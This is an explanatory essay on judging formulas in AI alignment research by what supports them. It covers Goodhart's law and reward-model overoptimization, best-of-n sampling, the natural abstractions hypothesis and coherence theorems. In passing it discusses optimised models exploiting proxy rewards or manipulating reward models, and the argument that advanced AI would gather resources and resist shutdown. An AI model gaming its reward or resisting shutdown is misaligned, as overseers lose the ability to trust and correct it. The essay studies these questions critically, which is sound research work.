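# Theorems, empirical fits and heuristics in AI alignment: how to judge a formula before relying on it

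## What theorems, empirical fits and heuristics each claim

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Its papers are full of mathematics, from proofs about reward functions to growth curves for capabilities and rough estimates of risk. The support for these formulas varies a great deal, even though they look similar on the page and are often called "laws".

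A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. An empirical fit is a formula whose shape a researcher chose, and whose constants they estimated, to match measurements. A heuristic formula expresses an analogy, a rule of thumb or a rough calculation, without a proof or a fit to support it.

A theorem rests entirely on its proof, and experiments neither strengthen nor weaken that support. A counterexample, which is a case that meets every assumption but breaks the conclusion, shows that the statement is false. A gap in the proof is less serious because the statement may still be true. Until somebody closes the gap, the statement is a conjecture, a precise mathematical statement that people believe but have not proved. A theorem leaves open everything outside its assumptions, and in alignment that usually includes whether any real system meets them. Applying the theorem to a real system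 requires a linking assumption, which no proof inside the mathematics can establish. This is a claim that a symbol in the mathematics corresponds to something in the world, for instance that the function written *r* stands for what users want.

Measurements support an empirical fit when they agree with it, and those not used to choose the curve count for far more than the rest. Because measurements scatter, one new point off the curve is only weak evidence against the fit, but a run of new points all on the same side is much stronger evidence. Even a fit that survives doesn't explain why the curve has its shape or show what happens beyond its tested range, the conditions under which anyone has compared the formula with data.

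It is often hard to name a result that would refute a heuristic formula. For example, the invented formula harm = optimisation pressure × proxy error has no unit for pressure and no way to measure error, so any outcome is consistent with it. If a heavily optimised system does no harm, one can conclude that the error was small. Once someone specifies how to measure all three terms, the formula becomes a hypothesis, which may well be false. Until then, it can still be useful as a checklist of quantities to watch.

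### The working vocabulary

Many of the field's formulas concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, one way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then tune the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs or actions, often a probability distribution over them. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use about the smallest policy possible. Their model takes no input and prints either 0 or 1, and its policy gives each a probability of one half.

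A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers use in place of what people want when they train or select a system. In the two-output model, let 1 earn one point and 0 earn none. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example of a proxy that can mislead. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to score length, and it will then keep favouring longer answers past the point where length helps. Measuring the gap between the proxy and the true goal requires some measure of the true goal, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges and call its score the "gold" reward.

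Best-of-n sampling changes a model's policy without retraining, by drawing n answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 2, the toy model returns 0 only if both draws are 0, so the new policy returns 1 with probability 3/4. With n = 4, that probability is 15/16.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and an old policy Q it is

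$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

with one term for each possible output x. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. For the toy model at n = 2 the sum is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. Identical policies give zero. It is not quite a distance, since swapping P and Q changes the answer (here to 0.14), but researchers use it as the standard gauge of how much optimisation a policy has undergone.

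Fitted constants are the numbers in a formula that come from data. Suppose a pupil scores 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0 after one, two and three hours of practice. A researcher who uses the formula "score = c × hours" will estimate c at about 1.99. But the researcher chose the straight line, and several other shapes would also fit the three points.

A confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, computed by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If judges prefer a tuned model's answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the interval for its true win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%. With 600 wins in 1,000, it narrows to about 57% to 63%. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sampling, so a formula's constants can have narrow intervals even if the formula has the wrong form.

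### Goodhart's law in three forms

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In alignment, it serves as a warning that optimizing hard for a proxy reward eventually harms the real goal. This rule of thumb applies to schools, hospitals and chatbots alike, but it doesn't specify how far one can optimize before the harm begins.

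For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. As d increases, the reward rises, peaks and then falls.

The theorem version has conditions instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential), some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and gaining essentially no true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, then true value rises without limit as the constraint on distance from the starting policy is loosened.

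The curve, the theorem and the slogan make different claims. The curve puts the turning point at a specific number of nats, for one family of models and one gold reward model. The theorem has no turning point. In its bad case, the final policy is about as good as the one the developers started from, so the effort is wasted but doesn't cause the harm described in the slogan. Its good case contradicts the slogan. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal.

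Other theorems described as Goodhart's law prove different things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes its result as a formalisation of Goodhart's law. The result is a lower bound on the number of bits the proxy must carry about the true reward for a sufficiently capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. The basic version assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome teaches the agent nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation, and it is a large one, because reward models are meant to generalise from examples. Their extension allows perfect generalisation within fixed groups of outcomes and none between them. Readers can therefore check a claim that Goodhart's law has been proved only if it comes with an author and a list of assumptions.

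A small result in the paper by Gao and colleagues illustrates how a theorem and a measurement can meet. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then the expected gold reward rises in a straight line with the proxy, at a slope of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the true value and the noise have equal variances, each extra proxy point brings, on average, half a point of true value. Under these assumptions, more optimisation gains less than the proxy indicates but never lowers the expected true value. In the experiments, however, the gold reward fell. The theorem still holds, but its assumptions can't fully describe those reward models. Either the noise had another distribution or something besides noise affected the results.

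### Why the kinds get mixed

Alignment researchers can test predictions and fix failures in current models, as other scientists and engineers do in their fields. But the systems that worry them most would be more capable than people in nearly every domain, and nobody has built one yet. Applying findings about current models to those systems means assuming that the findings carry over. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their own curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and the curves may break down once models can.

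AI alignment borrows ideas from other fields. Goodhart's law came from economics, worst-case reasoning came from computer science, and the habit of idealising a system until its equations become solvable is familiar from physics. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay from within agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), describes several things a theory can do and gives a precedent for each. Newton's mechanics gave numbers directly, such as ballistic trajectories. The equation E = mc² showed that extracting enormous energy from matter was possible in principle, long before anyone knew how. Chaos theory, combined with observations of the atmosphere, justified giving up on forecasting the weather a month ahead. Complexity theory lets a programmer reject an algorithm without timing it if its running time grows with the cube of the input size. According to the essay,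 agent foundations will probably yield mostly qualitative results like this last one. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on how much value the future holds if a powerful agent maximises a slightly wrong utility function, but by the essay's own account, no theorem supports any answer to that question.

A method's guarantees do not automatically hold when researchers borrow it from another field. Computer scientists prove a problem hard by reduction, showing that any solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Some alignment researchers reason in the same pattern about human values, which change over time. They argue that if aiming at a fixed goal through a proxy goes wrong, aiming at a changing one must be at least as difficult. They may well be right, but their step from the fixed goal to the changing one is a disputed judgement, not a theorem as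 it would be in computer science.

A single argument can also mix these kinds of claim. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from a standard decomposition of a trained model's error into three non-negative parts, moves on to theorems about Goodhart's law, and ends by calling for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. That call also depends on the paper's claim that the strong, harmful regime is "plausibly" the default under heavy optimisation, and it can be no firmer than that claim. "Plausibly" is the right word, because the theorems take the distribution of errors as given, and which distribution real systems have is an unsettled factual question.

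### Claims that change kind

Later work can change how a claim should be classified. Papers on best-of-n sampling, including the one by Gao and colleagues, long computed its KL divergence as log(n) − (n − 1)/n and treated this formula as exact. The two-output model is a counterexample. At n = 2 the formula gives 0.19 nats, but the true value is 0.13. At n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9, but the true value can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, for any n. Beirami and colleagues, who found the counterexample, also proved that the formula is always an upper bound.

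They also showed when the old use of the formula is harmless. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long text answers δ is tiny, and if it is one in a billion and n = 1,000, the error is below 0.002 nats. At n = 60,000, the largest value in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same δ guarantees only that the error is below about 7 nats, when the formula gives 10. A useful guarantee there requires a much smaller δ. The same paper proposes a better estimator and conjectures that its average never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical trials, but it has not been proved.

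Fits can acquire theorems too. The early part of the fitted curves, where gold reward climbs roughly with the square root of KL divergence, was at first simply a pattern in the measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a square-root ceiling in a toy model, a deliberately simplified system that isolates one mechanism. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains nothing on average. An inequality from information theory then limits the average gain of any policy within K nats of that ignorant one to at most

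$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest ceiling, σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 2, no method of selection can gain more than 2 points on average. A second ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of preference comparisons used to build the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model in place of people. For their smallest proxy, the predicted shape accounted for 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm for 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies, the predicted shape fit better when the preference labels were free of noise. The theorem therefore offers an explanation for the climb in true reward, which previously had none, but not for the later fall. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the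 best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Claims about the fall, which is the part Goodhart's law is about, still rest on fitted curves, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

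## Sorting a mathematical claim by what supports it

The following procedure separates the theorems, measurements and guesses that a single claim may combine.

1. Write the claim as a full sentence, with every "for all" and "there exists".
2. Split it into parts that could be true or false separately.
3. For each part, ask what would refute it.
4. Trace each part to the first source that proved it, measured it or merely asserted it.
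5. List the linking assumptions.
6. Give the whole no higher status than its weakest necessary part.

The word "necessary" matters in the last step because a flaw in one of two independent arguments for a conclusion doesn't affect the other. When every part must hold, the whole can't be more probable than its least probable part, and it is usually less probable. For example, three independent parts that each have an 80% chance of being true have only a 51% chance of all being true.

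The natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that many learning systems converge on similar concepts, is a good example to practise on. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed it over several years, mostly in blog posts. If he is right, an advanced AI system would contain concepts that people could recognise, and developers might be able to find "tree", or perhaps even "what people value", inside it. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split his programme into separate claims and checked which ones were supported by theorems.

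### Stating the hypothesis and splitting it

"Many learning systems converge on similar concepts" has at least two readings. It could mean that every pair of systems shares some concepts, which would be true even if each pair shared different ones. Or it could mean that most systems draw on one fairly small stock of concepts. Wentworth's programme depends on the second, stronger reading.

A claim about "most" systems is hard to test. One counterexample can't refute it, and nobody can count exceptions until someone specifies which systems belong to the class. Wentworth's working definition of the class was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which seems to include brains and neural networks but has a vague boundary.

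Chan and colleagues found nine claims in the programme. One is a background claim that good summaries of the universe are possible. For example, an engineer can predict what a chip will do from the voltages without tracking each electron.

Four more concern universality: learning systems draw on the same small stock of concepts, the stock is roughly discrete, general-purpose systems can learn all of it, and humans and machine-learning models are both such systems. Discreteness is easy to overlook. A system could track a gear's speed and its temperature, but it could also track some product of powers of the two, and varying the powers gives endlessly many slightly different concepts. The hypothesis requires that systems mostly avoid these mixtures.

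The remaining four are about the mathematics. One is that natural concepts depend only on redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. Another is that a particular formal definition captures this. The other two are that most information is not redundant, and that this is because of local interactions, noise and chaos. For example, a gear's rotation speed is redundant because you can work it out from any small patch of the gear, whereas you can't work out the exact velocity of one atom from a distant patch.

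One of these parts can be false while the other is true. Systems might converge on the same concepts even if redundancy describes those concepts badly, or redundancy might correctly describe concepts that only some systems learn.

They also need different evidence. A counterexample would refute a theorem about redundancy, but universality depends on what trained systems learn, and the evidence Chan and colleagues collected on that was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, but an early study of universality found features that appeared in one network and not in others. A 2023 study found that networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data. Results like these count against strong versions of universality, but they can't settle a claim about "most"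 systems.

### What the two main theorems prove

The Telephone theorem is named after the party game in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends on earlier ones only through the one before it. Information about the first variable can't grow along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. According to the theorem, the best prediction of the first variable from the nth also approaches a limit as n grows. This limiting prediction summarises the information about the first variable that survives far along the chain.

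Suppose the message has two bits. Every player repeats the first correctly and flips the second with probability 10%. The second bit is right about 55% of the time after 10 players and 50.6% after 20. As the number of players grows without bound, only the first bit helps predict the original message. Examples like this suggest that distant parts of the world affect each other only through small summaries.

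But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the surviving summary is small, because it also applies to players who never make mistakes. If they pass on a million bits perfectly, the summary contains a million bits.

Wentworth's summary was that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". Read plainly, this is a stronger claim than the theorem. Suppose the first player flips a bit with probability 1/8, the second with probability 1/16, and so on, halving each time. However long the chain, the bit stays right about 79% of the time, so part of the information is lost and part survives for ever. The predictions converge, consistent with the theorem, but successive predictions are never exactly equal.

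The other result generalises the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from the 1930s. The original theorem shows that, under some regularity conditions, only one class of distributions for independent measurements permits a summary that keeps all the evidence and stays the same size as the data grow. This class, the exponential family, includes the bell curve and coin tosses. For coin tosses, the number of heads contains all the evidence about the coin's bias, however long the run.

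Wentworth's version lets each variable interact with a few neighbours. Suppose a short list of numbers still captures everything the data X reveal about the unknown parameters Θ. Then, leaving aside a limited set of exceptional terms, the distribution has the form

$$P(X\mid\Theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\,h(X)\,\exp\Big(U(\Theta)\cdot\sum_i g_i(X_{N_i})\Big),$$

where each $X_{N_i}$ is a small group of neighbouring variables and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Such distributions are far easier to compute with than most. Wentworth wanted a tool for finding abstractions in real systems, and simply writing out the full distribution takes space that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

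This theorem assumes that a short summary exists. Wentworth has acknowledged that his theorems don't answer the harder question of why the world so often permits short summaries. He had hoped to connect the result to redundant information through a further proof, but that proof turned out to be wrong. He told Chan and colleagues that there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was false.

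### The critique and Wentworth's reply

Tracing each part to its source matters most for the claim that summaries are small. Wentworth had written that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary of much lower dimension than the system itself. He called this "basically proven", though he noted that nobody had yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues objected that the claim was precisely about that dimension. They wrote out formal proofs of both theorems, though some regularity conditions in the second still needed clarifying, and concluded that neither theorem supported universality, discreteness or low dimension. The arguments about redundant information were still proof sketches, and Wentworth told them that one of his own sketches was incorrect.

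The linking assumptions are also open to doubt. The theorems on power-seeking rely on a claim about which goals training produces. The Telephone theorem describes an infinite limit, so applying it assumes that the limit resembles the distances people care about. A gear's speed matters across a room, but noise wipes out information about it before it reaches another galaxy, so at infinite distance the speed would not count as an abstraction.

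The definitions also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles of equal mass follow a joint bell curve, with equal spread and a strong correlation. Each position then gives a good deal of information about the other, so the system contains redundant information. Physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and their separation, which are independent in this example, so the redundancy disappears under that description.

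Two systems can share information without sharing concepts. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function related an AI system's concepts to human ones, both would contain the same information, but nobody could in practice translate between them.

Wentworth agreed about infinite limits and representation, and said he was already working on both. He disputed the point about variables, arguing that physical interactions are local, so they favour variables that describe nearby patches of space. His critics doubted that this would rule out ordinary descriptions such as a centre of mass. He conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim" about low dimension. He had treated exact constraints as if they implied small summaries, an intuition from physics that he now thought was arguably false in general.

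The sharper disagreement was about method. Wentworth described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major experiments, only some small ones he had run. An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid simulation with simple rules, basically failed. Another, on an image-generating network, went quite well. He had not written up either. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and that for the details still open, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing.

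He defended informal proofs in a similar way. He thought researchers should formalise their work only once they know the right way to do it, because otherwise they end up proving things about the wrong definitions. He knew that the theory needed finite approximations but did not yet know how to handle them. He also thought academic incentives reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. The critics agreed that formalising the wrong setting helps little, but expected that more precision would get him to true results sooner.

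### What later work proved and refuted

Wentworth's more recent work with David Lorell, which is built on "natural latents", addresses approximation directly. A latent is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and it is tossed in two batches of 200. Once you know the coin's bias, the first batch gives you no more information about the second. You can also work out the bias almost with certainty from either batch alone. A latent with both properties, such as the bias here, is called natural.

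In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. They prove that the natural latent conditions are necessary and sufficient for one agent to be sure that its latents translate into the other's. The 2023 programme had no such theorem about translation. They argue only that "we should intuitively expect" trained systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents, so anyone citing that claim should keep the word "intuitively".

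*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample showing that the guarantee also fails when the agents agree only approximately. It uses two strings of a million random bits. In one distribution the second string is an exact copy of the first, so the natural latent is a million bits long. In another the strings are independent, and the natural latent is empty. One agent has the first distribution with one part in 2⁵⁰ of the second mixed in, and the other agent has the reverse. The KL divergence between the agents' distributions is then at most 50 bits (about 35 nats), yet their latents differ by about a million bits. Real systems trained on different data will never agree exactly, so this seriously limits what the translation theorem can show about them.

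Another result turned out to be false. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considered a latent that is nearly redundant across two observations, meaning that either observation alone reveals nearly everything about the latent that both reveal together. It claimed to prove that replacing this latent with a fresh random draw that depends on only one of the observations would give a new latent nearly as redundant as the old, and it gave a bound on the error. Jeremy Gillen commented on the post that one part of the proof felt like magic and made him suspicious. Within about two months, he and Alfred Harwood had disproved the theorem, as Lorell (2025) reported. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples themselves but had taken them for rounding errors.

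Lorell then published a new proof that measures error by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, whereas KL divergence can grow without limit when one distribution makes an outcome nearly impossible. "Approximately" therefore has a different meaning in the new result, and the new proof does not support later results that need the KL version.

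The episode supports both sides of the argument about formality. Wentworth was right that the theory needed a different, finite form, and proofs polished in 2023 would have been about the wrong objects. But Gillen and Harwood could refute the resampling theorem with a single counterexample because it had an explicit inequality, whereas a statement like "Information is either conserved or lost" is much harder to refute.

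A related claim, that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too, has changed status more than once. A latent is "stochastic" if some uncertainty about it remains after all the observations. For example, if a coin's label states its exact bias, the label is stochastic because two hundred tosses won't determine it. The tosses will usually show whether the bias is above or below one half, so that answer is nearly "deterministic". *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented the claim as a result and predicted that nearly all later work on natural latents would build on it. After counterexamples disproved the resampling theorem, the claim became a conjecture again. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes failed attempts to prove it by the people who had found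 the counterexamples, though their numerical evidence suggested that it was true. On 11 August 2026, a new post with "Redux" added to the original title again presented the claim as a result. Given this history, it would be sensible to wait for an independent check before building on it.

Tests on real systems have advanced less. One proposal is to search datasets for three variables, each of which accounts for the connection between the other two, since such triples indicate a stochastic natural latent. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in the area, and most of the output it lists is theory. The hypothesis as a whole is still empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. It depends on the claim that most learning systems share a stock of concepts, which no theorem has proved.

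### An older dispute about labels

Mathematicians argued over similar questions in the 1990s. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn published a proposal in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* about speculative mathematics, much of it inspired by physics. They valued speculation and likened its role to that of theoretical physics, and the role of rigorous proof to that of experiment. But they warned that if the person who speculates takes all the credit, others have little reason to supply the proof, and newcomers can't tell which results are safe to build on. They wanted authors to label speculative work, for instance by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and to leave a large share of the credit for whoever completes the proof.

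One of their cautionary examples was the geometer William Thurston, who had announced a sweeping theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. He replied in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding and that proofs are only one means to it. Early in his career he had rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject because they expected him to solve its remaining problems and because his papers conveyed little of how he thought. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead put his effort into lecture notes and teaching until others could prove such results themselves.

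Thurston's defence is strong where a community of experts can check ideas in conversation, but most readers of an alignment post have no such community. Wentworth wrote of one set of technical gaps that he was "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Chan and colleagues report that the two main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone fully formalised them, much as Jaffe and Quinn had predicted. A label takes only a few words and doesn't stop anyone from publishing an unfinished idea.

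The table gives status labels for claims that fall between the main kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Label it should carry | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture backed by numerical checks | Stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones, as *Small Steps* left the question | Conjecture; numerical evidence in favour, no proof | A proof or one counterexample |
| Proof sketch | The summaries in the Telephone theorem depend only on redundant information, as of 2023 | Claimed theorem; sketch only | A full proof that other people have checked |
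| Simulation result | The curve for gold reward found by Gao and colleagues | Empirical fit; one family of models, with a reward model in place of human judges | The same measurement with human judges |
| Theorem plus informal extension | *Natural Latents* | Theorem for agents with identical predictions; informal expectation for trained AI systems | Evidence about the latents that trained systems use |
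| Theorem repaired after a counterexample | The resampling result in Lorell's version | Theorem for Jensen–Shannon divergence; false for KL divergence | An error in the new proof |

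## Checking that a theorem exists and says what is claimed

A claim should be called a theorem only if somebody has proved that exact statement. A reader can check this by finding the statement in the source that contains the proof, looking for unstated conditions that the proof needs, and finding out who or what has verified the proof. Two well-known claims in alignment research went without these checks for years, one about how advanced agents will behave and the other about best-of-n sampling.

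### Coherence theorems

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have appealed to "coherence theorems" to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems. Their argument uses two technical terms. An agent maximises expected utility if one can assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

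1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected utility maximisation.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore their preferences will fit expected utility maximisation.

Writers often add that such systems would probably gather resources and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems people cite for step 1 and argued that none of them supports it.

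The usual citation is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
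- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem. An agent that breaks one of the conditions does not maximise expected utility, but the theorem does not show that it loses anything as a result. The other theorems on Thornley's list also fail to establish step 1, for different reasons.

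| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it does not give step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility maximisation. Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Neither result mentions dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | Someone can get an agent to accept bets that together lose for certain if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | It constrains beliefs and leaves preferences free |
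| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The complete class theorem comes closest to the missing result, and a hurried reader could mistake it for that result, but it doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley traced the claim in step 1 to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness in the derivation.

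### An agent with a gap in its preferences

An agent that has to choose between two options can do so without ranking them, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Suppose A is a job in Lisbon, A+ is the same job with an extra €100 a year, and B is a very different job in Oslo. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B. The extra €100 doesn't change that, so it has no preference between A+ and B either.

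This agent has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B, but it prefers A+ to A. Thornley calls its lack of preference between A and B a preferential gap. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer any small improvement on A, such as A+, to B. No utility function can represent a preferential gap. Lack of preference between A and B would require u(A) = u(B), and lack of preference between A+ and B would require u(A+) = u(B). Then u(A+) would equal u(A), but the agent's preference for A+ over A requires u(A+) > u(A).

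Now suppose the agent faces two choices in a row and knows about both in advance. First, it can accept A+ or turn it down for good. If it turns A+ down, it must choose between B and A. The agent might turn down A+, because it does not prefer A+ to B, and then take A, because it does not prefer B to A. It would end up in Lisbon without the €100, which is a dominated result. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could use it to extract money from the agent.

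But the agent's preferences don't force it into the trap. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after turning down A+, it takes B. It ends up with either A+ or B, and by its own preferences it has lost nothing.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming, and it can predict what it will do later. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent saw this choice coming, so it would not have turned down X if both Y and Z were worse. Z is therefore not worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would also prefer X to Z, which is a contradiction. So the agent does not prefer Y to Z, and choosing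 Z does not go against its preferences. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences of choices.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still end up with something worse than what it refused if it doesn't know what choices are coming. The same can happen to an agent with complete preferences, for example when it turns down a decent job in the hope of a better one. Thornley attributes such losses to ignorance, not to incomplete preferences.

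In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the four axioms. Their premises are disputable, for instance that the agent won't follow a rule like Thornley's. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so a problem with completeness affects all three. And he argues that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the alignment argument depends on a prediction that advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

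### The replies to Thornley

One commenter objected that Thornley had chosen a narrow definition of "coherence theorem" and then complained that nothing fitted it. The commenter preferred a looser definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which covers any result of the form "if an agent avoids harming itself in sense X, we can view it as having property Y". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem surely fits that definition.

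Thornley replied that his definition matched common usage and that the looser one didn't help. He argued that whatever one substitutes for X and Y, either no such theorem exists or the theorem can't support the argument. The commenter answered that the name of a rough category of results shouldn't depend on whether people's arguments from those results are valid.

The commenter has a point about the name, since a reader who saw only the title might think Thornley denied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem exists, which he didn't. But the argument about AI depends on step 1, whatever name is used, and nobody in the exchange produced a theorem that proves it.

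Wentworth and Lorell later published a small theorem of their own in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that only the final state matters. They prove that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, which makes all final states equally good. For example, suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms at each step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in room 1, it ends there even though it could have reached room 2, so the policy is optimal only if room 1 is worth at least as much as room 2. Starting in room 2 gives the reverse. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so all three must have the same value.

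This is a real theorem, and it answers the objection that coherence arguments are empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If utility depends only on the final state, some behaviour maximises no utility function except a trivial one. The theorem doesn't answer Thornley's objection, though. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms might well stay where it is, and it would never end up in a room that it considers worse than one it could have reached. Calling its behaviour a mistake requires assuming that it ranks the rooms, which means assuming that its preferences are complete.

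On this evidence, the accurate label for step 1 is "theorem for agents with complete preferences; no theorem for agents in general". The prediction about advanced AI depends on whether such systems will have complete preferences, and none of the cited theorems shows whether they will.

### A missing condition in the best-of-n formula

The best-of-n formula is an example of a correct calculation that became a false general claim. Beirami and colleagues list six papers, the earliest from 2020, that give the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy as exactly log(n) − (n − 1)/n. The two-output model described earlier is a counterexample.

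Sort a model's possible answers from the lowest reward to the highest, and give each draw a rank u between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.8 means that the answer beats 80% of what the model produces. The ranks of ordinary draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws has a rank of at most u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence between the two densities is

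$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the second integral equals −1/n.

Every step is correct, but the calculation measures how far the distribution of ranks has moved, while the papers needed a measure of how far the distribution of answers had moved. The two agree only if each answer has practically its own rank. A frequent answer covers a range of ranks. In the two-output model, the better output covers the entire upper half. When selection moves the rank from 0.6 to 0.99, the integral includes that change, although the model prints 1 in both cases. Merging many ranks into one answer can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is still an upper bound.

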